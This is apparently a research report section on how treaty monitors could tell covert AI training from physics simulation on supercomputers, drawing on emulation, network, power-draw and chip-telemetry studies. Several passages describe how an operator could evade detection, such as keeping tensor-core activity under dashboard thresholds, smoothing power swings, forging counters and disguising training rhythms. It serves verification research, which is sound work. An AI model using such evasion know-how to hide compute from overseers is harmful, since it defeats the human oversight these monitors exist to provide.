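Emulation can be much faster than native arithmetic on large matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied 32,768 × 32,768 matrices on a GB300, which contains B300 GPUs, and reached 74 trillion FLOP per second with emulation, compared with 1.1 trillion using the native circuits. On a B200, which has much faster native arithmetic, emulation was up to about 4.9 times as fast as native. Emulation was slower than native arithmetic on small matrices, and it can nearly triple the memory a calculation needs. It also lost accuracy when the entries of a matrix differed enormously in size.

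NVIDIA includes the scheme in its standard mathematical library, so laboratories can use it without special software. According to Matsuoka, the Genesis Mission has named Ozaki emulation as its fallback for accurate simulation on AI chips. *You Only Convert Twice* (2026) describes versions for 4-bit units and for operations beyond ordinary matrix multiplication.

Researchers disagree about how much of simulation will move to these units. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that less than 10% of supercomputing workloads could benefit, because most double-precision work does not consist of large matrix multiplications. They work for AMD, which is about to sell a chip with strong native double precision, but they are equally blunt about the weak double precision of AMD's MI455X. Agullo and colleagues, a group of 40 from universities, laboratories and chip companies, also see little point in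 simply swapping emulation into sparse or vector operations, where memory usually limits speed.

Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, argues that programmers can recast most of the important operations as FP8 matrix multiplications. If the conversion stays on the chip, it adds almost no memory traffic, and the idle AI units can do work that the few 64-bit circuits can't keep up with. For operations other than large matrix multiplication, his case rests mostly on a model, with measurements to follow. He concedes that a three-dimensional FFT of 1,024³ points would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300 with emulation, compared with 13 if memory were the only limit. He also concedes that multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, a common step in global solves, is still better done on native 64-bit circuits, given the current conversion overhead.

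The measurements so far support the more cautious view, so a monitor should expect codes with large dense matrices to look more like AI training first, and stencils and FFTs to do so later or not at all. If Matsuoka is right, a simulation could spend much of its time on the same FP8 multiplications as a training run.

This also weakens the draft treaty's idea of separating AI from simulation by limiting numerical precision. If monitors allowed only native double precision, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take almost five years on 10,000 B300s at half their peak. That would stop training on those chips, but simulations would also lose the emulation that makes the B300 useful for them. On the machines best suited to simulation, which have strong double precision, the limit would only slow training. El Capitan could train entirely in 64-bit numbers and still reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight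 days at half its peak.

### Communication and rhythm

The chips' network traffic is harder to disguise by changing the number format. Training sends gigabytes among all the chips at every step, whereas a stencil code, which updates each point in a grid using nearby points, sends only the values at the edges of each chip's part of the grid to a few neighbouring chips. A monitor could probably tell the two apart from the volume and direction of traffic alone.

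Fourier transforms are harder to distinguish from training. A three-dimensional transform of 1,024³ points in double precision has about 17 GB of data, and most of it crosses the network when the chips rearrange it. That is comparable to the gradients of an 8-billion-weight model. The chips rearrange the data through an all-to-all exchange, which differs from an all-reduce but also occurs in some training. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the model, and chips use all-to-all exchanges to send tokens to one another (*Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026)).

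Training has a rhythm because the chips alternate between computing and exchanging data. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, each cycle takes between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. The chips compute for 55–80% of the cycle and draw about 30% less power for the rest. These values come from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which cites grid monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle per second.

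*EasyRider* (2026) reports a much deeper dip, in which the power draw of large clusters falls by 80–95% within a fraction of a second at the end of an iteration. The size of the dip depends on how much the software overlaps communication with computing and on whether the operator smooths the power draw. Some mixture-of-experts runs spend more than half of each cycle communicating. Cycle length also varies, because an overheated chip or a congested link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for seconds or hours. A monitor therefore has to look for a repeating cycle without knowing its exact shape or frequency.

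Simulations have cycles too. LSMS leaves the GPU almost idle between bursts because only its matrix inversion runs there. Jain and colleagues found that each of its iterations lasted tens of seconds, which would be easy to distinguish from a one-second cycle. But a programmer can choose a simulation's grid size so that each time step takes one second. A radar program that processes one antenna sweep per second would also have a one-second cycle, without anyone intending it.

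Duration also does little to distinguish training from simulation. Training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 4 to 60 million takes 250,000 to 3.75 million nearly identical steps. At one second per step, that is between three days and six weeks. A long simulation can run just as steadily for as long and, like training, pause occasionally to save its state.

A program that combines low-precision matrix multiplication, a large data exchange every second or so, and days of repetition is much more likely to be training than one with only one of these features, because few conventional simulations would have all three. An operator who knows this can change whichever feature is easiest to change, so the combination is more useful for identifying an honest operator's programs than a deceptive one's.

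### Neural networks inside the simulation

Even the combination is less informative when the simulation contains neural networks. A program might update most of its cells in double precision and use a neural network to approximate the chemistry or material behaviour in each cell. It would switch between stencils and low-precision matrix multiplication within a single time step. Świrydowicz and colleagues suggest that such networks could replace some computationally intensive parts of a solver, with a conventional calculation to correct the result.

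Some of these programs also run a backward pass without training anything. A network for molecular dynamics typically predicts the energy of a group of atoms. The force on each atom is the rate at which this energy changes as the atom moves, and software can calculate it with a backward pass through the network. The arithmetic resembles that of a training step, but the weights stay the same.

Strictly speaking, a computation is training only if it updates the model's weights. A common optimizer needs fewer than 20 FLOP per weight for each update, while the forward and backward passes need 24 million per weight with a batch of 4 million tokens. The update is therefore less than a millionth of the arithmetic, and a monitor would normally have to infer it from the computation and communication around it.

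### How much machine time a run takes

The size of a forbidden run determines how thorough the monitor has to be. The draft treaty counts either the total operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't reduce the count by training in FP8. If each H100 achieves the 10^15 FLOP per second that Scher and colleagues assume (half its FP8 peak), a run takes this share of a year's machine time:

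share = size of the run ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × seconds in a year)

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so 10,000 H100s can perform roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training in that time. The table repeats this calculation for the treaty's three limits and for 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a US executive order required developers to report training runs until its repeal in January 2025.

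| Size of run | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s | Share of a year on 10,000 H100s | Same work spread over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval required) | 7.3 days | 17 minutes | 0.003% | a third of a chip |
| 10^23 FLOP (limit on further training) | 73 days | 2.8 hours | 0.03% | 3 chips |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban) | 2 years | 28 hours | 0.3% | 32 chips |
| 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | 117 days | 32% | 3,200 chips |

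A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy a third of the machine for a year. The monitor could miss most of the evidence and still notice it, and a laboratory could hardly explain it as a surrogate model. A run at the treaty's ban threshold would take only 28 hours of the full machine, or 32 of its 10,000 chips for a year. If the monitor verified 99% of the chip time, the other 1% would be enough for three such runs. The monitor would have to account for more than 99.7% of the chip time to rule out one banned run, and more than 99.997% to rule out an unapproved run of 10^22 FLOP.

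These shares assume efficient training. A hidden run that is only a tenth as efficient takes ten times the machine time, so reaching the banned amount of training would take about 3% of the year. Anything that makes hidden training less efficient therefore helps the monitor, even if it doesn't expose the run directly.

Faster chips have the opposite effect. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 17.5 quadrillion FLOP per second in FP8, nearly nine times the H100. Ten thousand Rubin chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three hours, or 0.04% of a year. The same threshold is easy to police on a smaller, older machine. Linköping University estimates that its Berzelius supercomputer, with 480 A100s, would need 150 days, or 41% of a year, to train Llama 3 8B, a run that the treaty would still allow.

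## What records from working computing centres show

Computing centres already record what their machines do and use the records to find faulty or wasteful jobs, plan purchases and sometimes catch misuse. The records come from busy machines that run both simulation and AI, so they can show whether the differences between the two are visible in practice.

### Identifying jobs by their software

The simplest way to find out what a job does is to look up its software. Weakley, Michael and colleagues did this for two machines at Indiana University in *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*. The tool XALT recorded which programs each job ran. After reviewing the programs and the users' project descriptions, a panel of experts classed 53% of 645 programs as part of AI work. These programs took up 63% of the running time. The panel had no independent record to check its labels against, so the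 study gives no error rate.

The Indiana records also show that jobs can leave much of their booked GPU time idle. Of 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs between July 2020 and March 2023, 53% never used them. Across all the jobs, GPUs were active 11% of the time on average. If a monitor counted booked chip time as used, an operator could hide a training run in the hours that other jobs had booked and left idle.

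*Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) studied Lisa, a Dutch national computing cluster. Its administrators knew from the software libraries that over 90% of the jobs on its GPU nodes were machine learning. Those nodes made up 15% of the cluster but used 39% of its energy. Machine-learning jobs ran for 2.7 hours on average, compared with 0.8 hours for other jobs. Lisa's sensors recorded power only every 30 seconds, often enough to calculate energy use but far too slowly to show a training cycle of about a second.

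Software names are of little use against an operator who wants to hide something, because a user can rename a program in seconds. Many scientists also leave the compiler's default name, "a.out", which doesn't identify the program. Performance measurements don't depend on the name. Gallo, White and colleagues applied machine learning to job records and found that widely shared scientific programs have characteristic signatures.

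### A minute of telemetry

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, tested how much a short recording reveals about a training job. They ran 3,430 training jobs on an MIT cluster with 448 NVIDIA V100 GPUs and labelled each by hand with its neural-network design. Some of the 26 designs were very similar, such as the 11-layer and 16-layer versions of one image-recognition network. Each recording covered about a minute on one GPU, with utilisation, memory use, temperature and power read nine times per second.

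The best baseline method was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It identified the correct design for 93% of recordings from the middle of a job, using only 28 numbers per recording. These numbers described how much each of the seven sensors' readings varied and how much each pair varied together. Accuracy fell to 82% for recordings from the first minute of a job, possibly because many networks load their data in similar ways.

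These scores may be somewhat too high. There were about five recordings per job, because many jobs used several GPUs, so recordings of one job could have ended up in both the training and the test data. The larger limitation is that every job was training a neural network, so the challenge did not test whether simulation looks different from training. It does show that a minute of ordinary telemetry can distinguish closely related neural networks, which means that telemetry could also reveal details an operator wants to keep secret.

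Zou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines*, studied a problem closer to a monitor's task. They trained classifiers to separate illicit from authorised work on three generations of GPU machines, and reached over 95% accuracy. Their method has to learn the workloads' signatures beforehand. A monitor at a weapons laboratory could record plenty of AI training elsewhere, but would have no recordings of the laboratory's authorised work.

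### Simulations and AI in the same group

Jain and colleagues, whose grouping by arithmetic and memory use mixed simulations with AI programs, also grouped programs by power draw. They did this on AMD's MI300X, a close relative of the chip in El Capitan, in four steps:

1. Record the chip's power every one to two milliseconds.
2. Keep the readings that are at least half of the chip's rated power, which is 750 watts.
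3. Sort these readings into narrow bands, and calculate the share in each band. This gives a list of numbers for each program.
4. Compare the lists, and merge the most similar programs into groups.

The measure of similarity is the cosine distance between two lists *a* and *b*:

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

It is zero if two programs spend the same proportions of their high-power time in each band. Many programs briefly exceeded the chip's rated power, and the researchers named the groups after these spikes. All three groups contained both simulation and AI:

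| Group | Simulations | AI programs |
|---|---|---|
| High-spike | LAMMPS (molecular dynamics), LULESH (shock waves), LSMS (materials) | Image generation, language-model inference, training of an image-recognition network |
| Mixed | MILC (particle physics) with a large grid | Training of Llama 2 |
| Low-spike | MILC with a small grid | Llama 3 inference with small batches |

Some matches were very close. When Jain and colleagues added Qwen1.5-MoE, a language model running inference, its nearest neighbour was the large MILC physics simulation, at a distance of 0.01. They could use the simulation's power spikes to predict the language model's with an error of about 5%.

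A monitor might still be able to tell the programs apart. Jain and colleagues wanted to predict how programs respond to a lower clock speed, so they grouped programs that behave alike. Their method also ignores the order of the readings, so it doesn't use the long idle stretches that set LSMS apart from Llama inference. A detector that recorded the sequence could use them, but the sequence also contains more information about the program than a summary does.

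### A simple set of rules

Some centres sort jobs with fixed thresholds. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) reports that German centres have tried such simple rules. Machine learning on the full recordings is feasible but difficult, it says, because jobs vary widely in length and size. Staff at many of the centres still look for faulty jobs by hand.

The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* has a complete set of rules. The institute, which is part of Harvard University, uses them in a dashboard that sorts each GPU into one of twelve categories every time it refreshes. The dashboard reads counters for the chip's tensor cores (its matrix-multiplication units), its double-precision units, its memory and its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks that contain the arithmetic units. It goes through the rules in order and applies the first that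 fits. These five matter most here:

| Order | Label | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tensor-heavy compute | Tensor cores at least 50%, SMs at least 60% |
| 3 | Tensor compute | Tensor cores at least 15%, SMs at least 40% |
| 4 | FP64 / HPC compute | Double-precision units at least 20%, SMs at least 50% |
| 6 | Memory-bound | Memory at least 50%, SMs below 50% |
| 7 | Compute-heavy | SMs at least 80% |

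The fourth rule, meant to catch scientific work, should detect a conventional simulation that does a lot of double-precision arithmetic, but it would miss the simple heat-flow stencil from the previous section. An H100's memory can move about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which at 0.5 FLOP per byte supports only 1.7 trillion FLOP per second, enough to keep the double-precision units busy 5–10% of the time. The dashboard would probably label the stencil "compute-heavy", because an SM counts as active even while it waits for data.

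The dashboard would also mislabel simulations that emulate double precision on the tensor cores, because they would meet the second or third rule and the dashboard would never check the fourth. It would do the same to a simulation that spends a sixth of its time running a surrogate model on the tensor cores. The rules also don't separate training from inference, since the institute describes "tensor-heavy compute" as either training or large-scale inference.

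An operator could also get a training run labelled as science by keeping tensor-core activity just below 15% and filling some of the remaining time with pointless double-precision arithmetic. At 14% of their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about four days, compared with 28 hours at half of peak. Most operators who wanted a secret model would accept that delay. The institute built the dashboard to help users use their GPUs more efficiently, and the rules don't have to withstand deception for that purpose.

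### Messages between processors

Network traffic may be a better guide to the type of program. *Unsupervised KPIs-Based Clustering of Jobs in HPC Data Centers* (Halawa, Díaz Redondo and Fernández Vilas, 2023) compared monitoring data from one centre, including processor use, memory use and network traffic. The network measurements separated the jobs into the clearest groups.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory studied such traffic in more detail. Most large simulations send data between processors using a standard set of commands called the Message Passing Interface (MPI). In *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, Peisert (2010) used logs that listed the sender, receiver, command, number of bytes and number of repetitions, but not the data in the messages.

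Peisert trained classifiers mostly on runs with 64 processors and tested them on runs with 256. Peisert first described each processor separately, which worked badly. None of the four methods recognised Cactus, an astrophysics code, on any processor. Peisert then summarised each run in a dozen numbers, such as the average share of other processors that each one contacted. With these summaries, the two best methods classified eight of the nine test runs correctly, although three of the nine came from the same code with different settings.

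The ninth run was Hypre, a program that solves large sets of equations. It was missing from the training data, so the classifiers had no correct label for it and identified it as another program. A monitor at a classified site would face this problem with almost every job. One remedy is an open-set classifier, which can report that a job matches nothing in its training data. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* describes one for power recordings, designed to cope with new kinds of work. But a result of "unknown" would be of little use if most of the permitted work is also unknown to the monitor.

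A later study was much larger. Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012), in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, collected 1,681 logs from 29 scientific codes, with runs on up to 16,384 processors. They scored their classifiers with two measures. Precision is the share of records labelled as a given program that really belong to it, and recall is the share of that program's records that the classifier finds. The F1 score combines them:

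F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best classifier's average F1 score was 88% on single log entries. A monitor who combined thousands of entries from one run might do better. But Whalen and colleagues drew their training and test entries from the same pool of logs, so the classifier had probably seen other entries from the runs it was tested on. Its score on completely new runs could be lower.

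Most of the classifiers' errors came from confusing programs that use the same type of algorithm. PARATEC was the hardest program to recognise, with a recall of 63%, and the classifiers often confused it with VASP, which is also a materials code. Whalen and colleagues expected the classifiers to be much better at identifying the type of algorithm than the exact program, though they did not measure this. Knowing the type would be enough for a monitor who only wants to rule out training.

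None of the 29 codes trained a neural network, so the studies do not show how often a classifier would mistake a simulation for training. Most training software on NVIDIA chips exchanges gradients through NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, which an MPI log would not record, so the monitor would need to measure traffic on the network itself. The communication pattern may also reveal something about the input. When scientists ran the molecular dynamics code NAMD with different arrangements of molecules, different processors exchanged data.

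### From one rack to the building's edge

All the measurements so far come from software or counters inside the operator's machine. A power meter can sit outside it, as Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recognizing HPC Workloads*. However, the meter shows only the combined power use of everything that draws power through it.

Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, measured how much information remains after this addition. They put a single sensor on the power supply of a rack at Lawrence Berkeley and recorded the current 120 times per second. The rack had 36 nodes with ordinary processors and no accelerators. Copos and Peisert ran twelve scientific benchmarks 50 times each, always with the same input, and trained a random forest to recognise each benchmark from the recordings.

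When one program ran on the rack at a time, the classifier recognised most programs with precision and recall of up to about 90%. Results were generally weaker when other programs ran at the same time, and they varied with the program and the number of others, but the best case reached 97% precision and 95% recall. Copos and Peisert calculated the best result that any classifier could get from the recordings, and theirs came close to it. A better algorithm would have helped little, because the information was lost when the nodes' currents were added together.

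El Capitan has 320 times as many nodes as that rack. Individual programs could hardly be identified from a meter on the building's main supply, but one very large training run might still be detectable, because its chips change their power draw together. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that tens of thousands of GPUs can speed up or pause at the same moment, shifting a data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts. If a training run used all of El Capitan and its power draw fell by 30% during each exchange of data, as in Kimpson and colleagues' model, the draw would swing by about 11 megawatts every second or so. A run using 1% of the machine would cause a swing of only 0.1 megawatts.

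Operators increasingly smooth out these power swings because rapid changes can damage equipment and disturb the electricity grid. They can run useless arithmetic on chips that are waiting for data, or install batteries and capacitors to even out the demand. NVIDIA now builds energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks. With good smoothing, a meter at the building's edge would show a nearly flat line during training. A meter between the storage and the chips would still record the swings, unless the chips were doing useless arithmetic to keep their power use steady. Smoothing equipment is not suspicious in itself, so the monitor would have to negotiate for meters between that equipment and the chips.

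Total energy use is harder to disguise, but it is weak evidence of the type of work. El Capitan would need about 1,080 megawatt-hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, based on 30 hours at its full 36 megawatts. A site that draws an average of 0.12 megawatts uses that much in a year. Electricity bills could therefore rule out a run of that size only at very small sites, and more efficient chips would lower the limit.

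The building's meter is more useful as a check on other meters. If a monitor measures each group of nodes, their combined power plus cooling and losses should equal what enters the building. A persistent gap would suggest undeclared computers. The monitor can't know the cooling and losses exactly, so it might miss a hidden cluster that draws 1% of the site's power, but it should detect one that draws 20%.

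### Cooperative users and open programs

In all of these studies, the centre cooperated with the investigators. Several of the studies aimed to catch misuse, and Copos and Peisert mention researchers who used a US government supercomputer to mine digital currency in 2014. The suspects were individual users, and the centre ran the scheduler, sensors and logs honestly. Under a treaty, the centre itself would be the suspect. Copos and Peisert also say they did not consider users who try to evade detection.

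The AI jobs were also small. On Lisa, 99.6% of machine-learning jobs ran on a single node with at most a handful of GPUs. Large training runs have stronger periodic patterns and much heavier network traffic, so they may be easier to recognise, but the records from academic centres can't confirm this.

Lisa's users submitted an average of 4,522 generic jobs and 618 machine-learning jobs per day. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the generic jobs would raise about 45 false alarms daily. Ignoring short jobs would remove most of these alarms, since half of the generic jobs finished within 24 seconds. An operator could evade this filter by splitting a training run into short jobs, but would lose time saving and reloading the model between them.

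None of the programs in these studies was classified. Copos and Peisert note that at many centres, 10 to 50 programs account for 60–80% of the work. If the same is true of weapons laboratories, a fairly small set of reference recordings would cover most jobs. But the laboratory would have to make the recordings itself, and the monitor could not check that each one came from the program named on its label.

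Tests on Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified counterpart, could give monitors a first estimate of the false alarm rate for physics codes. The estimate might not hold for classified codes, or even for the same codes run on classified inputs, because a larger grid moved MILC from the low-spike group to the mixed group.

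## Laboratory tests of workload detection from chip telemetry and power draw

The computing centres in the previous section could trust their own sensors, and few of their users had anything to hide. In 2026 two teams ran experiments closer to the conditions a monitor would face. They recorded AI training, inference and other programs on modern accelerators, built a classifier to detect the training, and then tried to fool it. One team used readings from the chip itself, and the other used a probe on the chip's power cable.

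### Readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari ran the larger experiment, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, in June 2026. They used NVML, a software interface for monitoring NVIDIA chips, to read nine counters once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the host computer. Reading these counters doesn't noticeably slow the chip. A rival method, WAVE, uses more detailed counters, but collecting them makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long to run.

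The team made 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200, with up to eight chips at a time. Of these, 867 trained neural networks, including 421 designed to disguise the training. Another 352 performed inference, and 185 did no AI work.

Software cut the readings into 30-second windows and reduced each window to 166 numbers, such as the average power draw, its spread and how regularly it repeated. Two random forests then classified the window in turn:

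1. The first decides whether the work is AI, using all 166 numbers.
2. If it is, the second decides whether the work is training or inference. It ignores the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed and uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings, so it can't simply memorise how much power a certain model draws on a certain chip.

The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows, with a false alarm rate of 3.06%. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

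The classifier also worked on chip models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari held out each of the nine models in turn, training the classifier on the other eight. It made no mistakes on eight of the held-out models and was more than 99% accurate on the B200, though this test seems to have covered only undisguised programs. When the classifier was trained on just one model, its accuracy stayed above 90% if both the training and test chips were data-centre chips, but often fell below 50% if it was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre chip. A monitor could therefore prepare a classifier on its own chips before an inspection, provided it had several kinds. But the training chips had run many of the same programs as the test chip, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier would work on unfamiliar programs. All nine models were also made by NVIDIA, while El Capitan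 uses AMD chips.

### A probe on the power cable

In September 2026 Gargiulo and Kulp published an experiment that doesn't need the chip's own readings. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current from the magnetic field they produce, around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded about 10 million samples per second for five seconds at a time.

They made 930 such recordings. Seventeen open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, were each recorded ten times running inference and ten times in each of three forms of training. The other 250 recordings covered 24 short non-AI programs and an idle chip. The classifier again had two stages and used 30 numbers per recording, most of them describing how the signal's power was spread over different frequencies. It correctly sorted 97% of recordings into training, inference or non-AI, even though its training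 data included none of the language models it was tested on. A classifier that always answered "training" would have scored 55%.

The optimizer update, which inference lacks, was what gave training away most clearly. The arithmetic units have less to do during the update, so the current briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the drop like this:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current ÷ typical current)

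If the current falls to a third of its usual level, for example, the dip's depth is about 0.67. An idle moment also produces a dip, so the researchers added a frequency check. During an update, most of the signal is below 10 kHz, whereas an idle chip produces mostly high-frequency noise. They used this rule to re-examine recordings that the classifier had labelled as inference.

A monitor would not need such a fast recorder. Gargiulo and Kulp repeated the analysis at lower sampling rates, and accuracy fell only slightly:

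| Samples per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% |
| 1.2 million | 95.8% |
| 153,000 | 94.9% |
| 76,000 | 92.1% |
| 38,000 | 94.6% |

At two bytes per sample, probes on 10,000 chips in a supercomputer would produce about 195 GB of data per second at the highest sampling rate, but less than 1 GB per second at the lowest.

### What the monitor has to trust

An operator who controls the computer that reads the counters can make up the readings, or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say that their result depends on three hardware guarantees:

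1. The monitoring software must read the counters through a path that the operator can't tamper with.
2. The chip must sign the readings, with protection against replaying old ones, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the monitor.
3. The hardware must verify the monitoring software when it starts, so that the operator can't swap in a classifier that labels everything as inference.

They did not build or test hardware that provides these guarantees. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use, and that a privileged host can forge or reset its counters. The 98.2% is therefore what a monitor could achieve with a kind of chip that doesn't exist yet.

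The current probe avoids this problem because the monitor owns it. But the monitor needs physical access to every chip it measures and, as Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge, probably a permanent presence on site. The monitor also has to be sure that the probe measures all the relevant current. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson used the same kind of probe on the same type of chip and notes that it missed the power the chip draws through its slot in the computer. The H200 in both experiments was a plug-in card with its own cable. El Capitan's chips sit in sockets and combine a GPU with ordinary processor cores, so engineers would have to find another place for the probe, and it would measure both kinds of processor together.

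Chip telemetry and power readings at the wall could be used to check each other. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer plugged into a cheap power meter. For undisguised work, each extra watt the GPU reported came with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Some disguises kept the CPU busy, which showed on the meter but not in the GPU's counters. A desktop has one GPU, though, and the same comparison for a rack would have to allow for cooling, networking and dozens of other chips.

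Even a perfect power meter can't measure precisely how much computing took place, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the clock speed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these variations on NVIDIA A100s. In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in its declared number format. With the strongest additional checks they considered, the figure fell to 5.9%. On 10,000 H100s over a year, 5.9% would still be enough for about 18 training runs at the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

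Monfared and colleagues examined the hardest case, in which neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. Their monitor sends the chip a puzzle containing fresh random numbers, checks the answer and measures how long it took. The puzzles require a large parallel search, a long chain of steps that the chip can't run in parallel, or matrix multiplication. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer arrives late. When they ran a search puzzle alongside language models on an NVIDIA T4, a small model delayed the answers moderately and a larger one delayed them more.

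Another of their tests checks whether the operator has left part of the chip's memory untouched. The monitor fills that part with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that uses all of the data. An operator who has moved the data elsewhere to make room has to fetch it over a slower link, which causes a delay the monitor can detect.

These tests show how busy a chip is but not what it is doing, and a weapons simulation would delay the chip's answers just as training would. The tests could help confirm that chips declared idle are idle, which matters because 32 H100s could complete a banned run in a year. But Monfared and colleagues call the measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs, and accept that one chip could answer for another of the same model. This is a problem for supercomputers, which have thousands of identical chips. The laboratory would also have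 to let an outsider's messages reach a classified machine and let the answers out.

| | Chip counters | Current probe | Timed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Monfared and colleagues |
| What the monitor learns | Whether the chip is training | Whether the chip is training | How busy the chip is |
| What it must trust | The counters, the signing of readings and the monitoring software | The probe, and that no relevant current bypasses it | That the intended chip did the work |
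| Access it needs | Secure hardware on every chip | A guarded probe on every chip | Messages to and from every chip |

### The non-AI samples

At a weapons laboratory, most of what a monitor sees would be physics simulation, and neither detection experiment included a full simulation code.

Gargiulo and Kulp's 24 non-AI programs each repeat one basic operation, such as sorting a list, copying memory, adding up numbers or multiplying matrices. Several of the operations are building blocks of neural networks. Two Fourier transforms and the multiplication of a sparse matrix by a vector are the closest to scientific work. None of the matrix multiplications is labelled as double precision.

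Each program repeated the same work for the whole five-second recording. A real simulation code alternates between several kinds of work, and the current may well dip whenever the chip waits for data or moves from arithmetic to memory-heavy work. Gargiulo and Kulp set their dip rule so that it raised no additional false alarms on their own recordings, but few of the recorded programs had such phases. The rule added false alarms when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, and a multiphysics code might trigger it constantly.

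Rahman and Tajdari's 185 non-AI runs are more varied. They consist of 65 runs of scientific programs (such as Fourier transforms and simulations of bodies that attract one another), 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of graphics or video processing, 34 of an idle chip and 14 miscellaneous runs. They cover fewer than twenty different programs, and scientific work accounts for under 5% of all the runs in the study. The average run lasted less than three minutes. None used more than eight chips, so the data include no communication among a supercomputer's thousands of nodes.

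A fair test would also keep whole programs out of the training data, since a monitor's classifier will not have been trained on classified codes. Rahman and Tajdari's main test held out only individual runs, so the classifier might have learned from other runs of the same program. In another test they left out one undisguised workload at a time, and average accuracy was 97.6%. This is more relevant to a weapons laboratory, but the average covers training, inference and non-AI work together, so it could hide a few programs that the classifier always got wrong. Gargiulo and Kulp kept entire language models out of the training data, but don't clearly explain how they divided the non-AI recordings in their main test.

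The 3.06% false alarm rate has the same weakness, because it combines inference with everything else that isn't training. If all runs produced the same number of windows, scientific programs would supply about 12% of the non-training windows. The published figures would then be consistent with a false alarm rate for science anywhere from zero, if the classifier never mistook a scientific program for training, to about 25%, if all the false alarms came from scientific programs.

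In Kimpson's experiment, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, one of the classifiers raised no alarms during 57 minutes of non-AI work on a single chip. This adds a little evidence, but the programs were again simple ones, such as repeated matrix multiplication, and the test was too short to establish a low alarm rate. The result is statistically compatible with up to 3.2 alarms per chip per hour, or about 770,000 a day on 10,000 chips.

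### Disguised training and its cost

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed and tested new ways to hide training from the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on the results. They ended up with twenty families of disguise.

Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it caught every later use of it. A state that wanted to cheat would not supply examples, so the more useful test is whether the classifier can catch a disguise after learning only from other disguises. In that test, it caught an average of 95.2% of AI training hidden by people who had no knowledge of the classifier. The average was 92.2% when the test included disguises by people who had studied its internal workings. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote this average as 98.2%, which is the accuracy over the whole collection.) The classifier caught the most successful family of disguises only 43% of the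 time. It caught at least 99.6% of disguises that spread the training over several chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises in another 680 recordings. They trained a classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the other 48–88% of the time, depending on the language model, but the dip rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

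Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to disguise training from a power meter on a whole building. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of these runs, while the operator needed about 93% more computing to train a model equally well. The other 13% would be hard to catch even with more time, because most looked too much like permitted work for further observation to add evidence.

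Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". They argue that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. The operator can spread out or reduce this work, but can't avoid it. Scher and Thiergart were much more pessimistic in November 2024, before either experiment. They expected many methods based on power draw and similar measurements to be "easily spoofable", perhaps by training 20% more slowly.

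The experiments support Rahman and Tajdari on the narrow point. Of the disguises Gargiulo and Kulp measured, the one that slowed training least still slowed it by more than 20%, and a classifier trained on the other disguises detected nearly all of the training disguised this way. A disguise that slows training only modestly probably won't evade a well-prepared detector.

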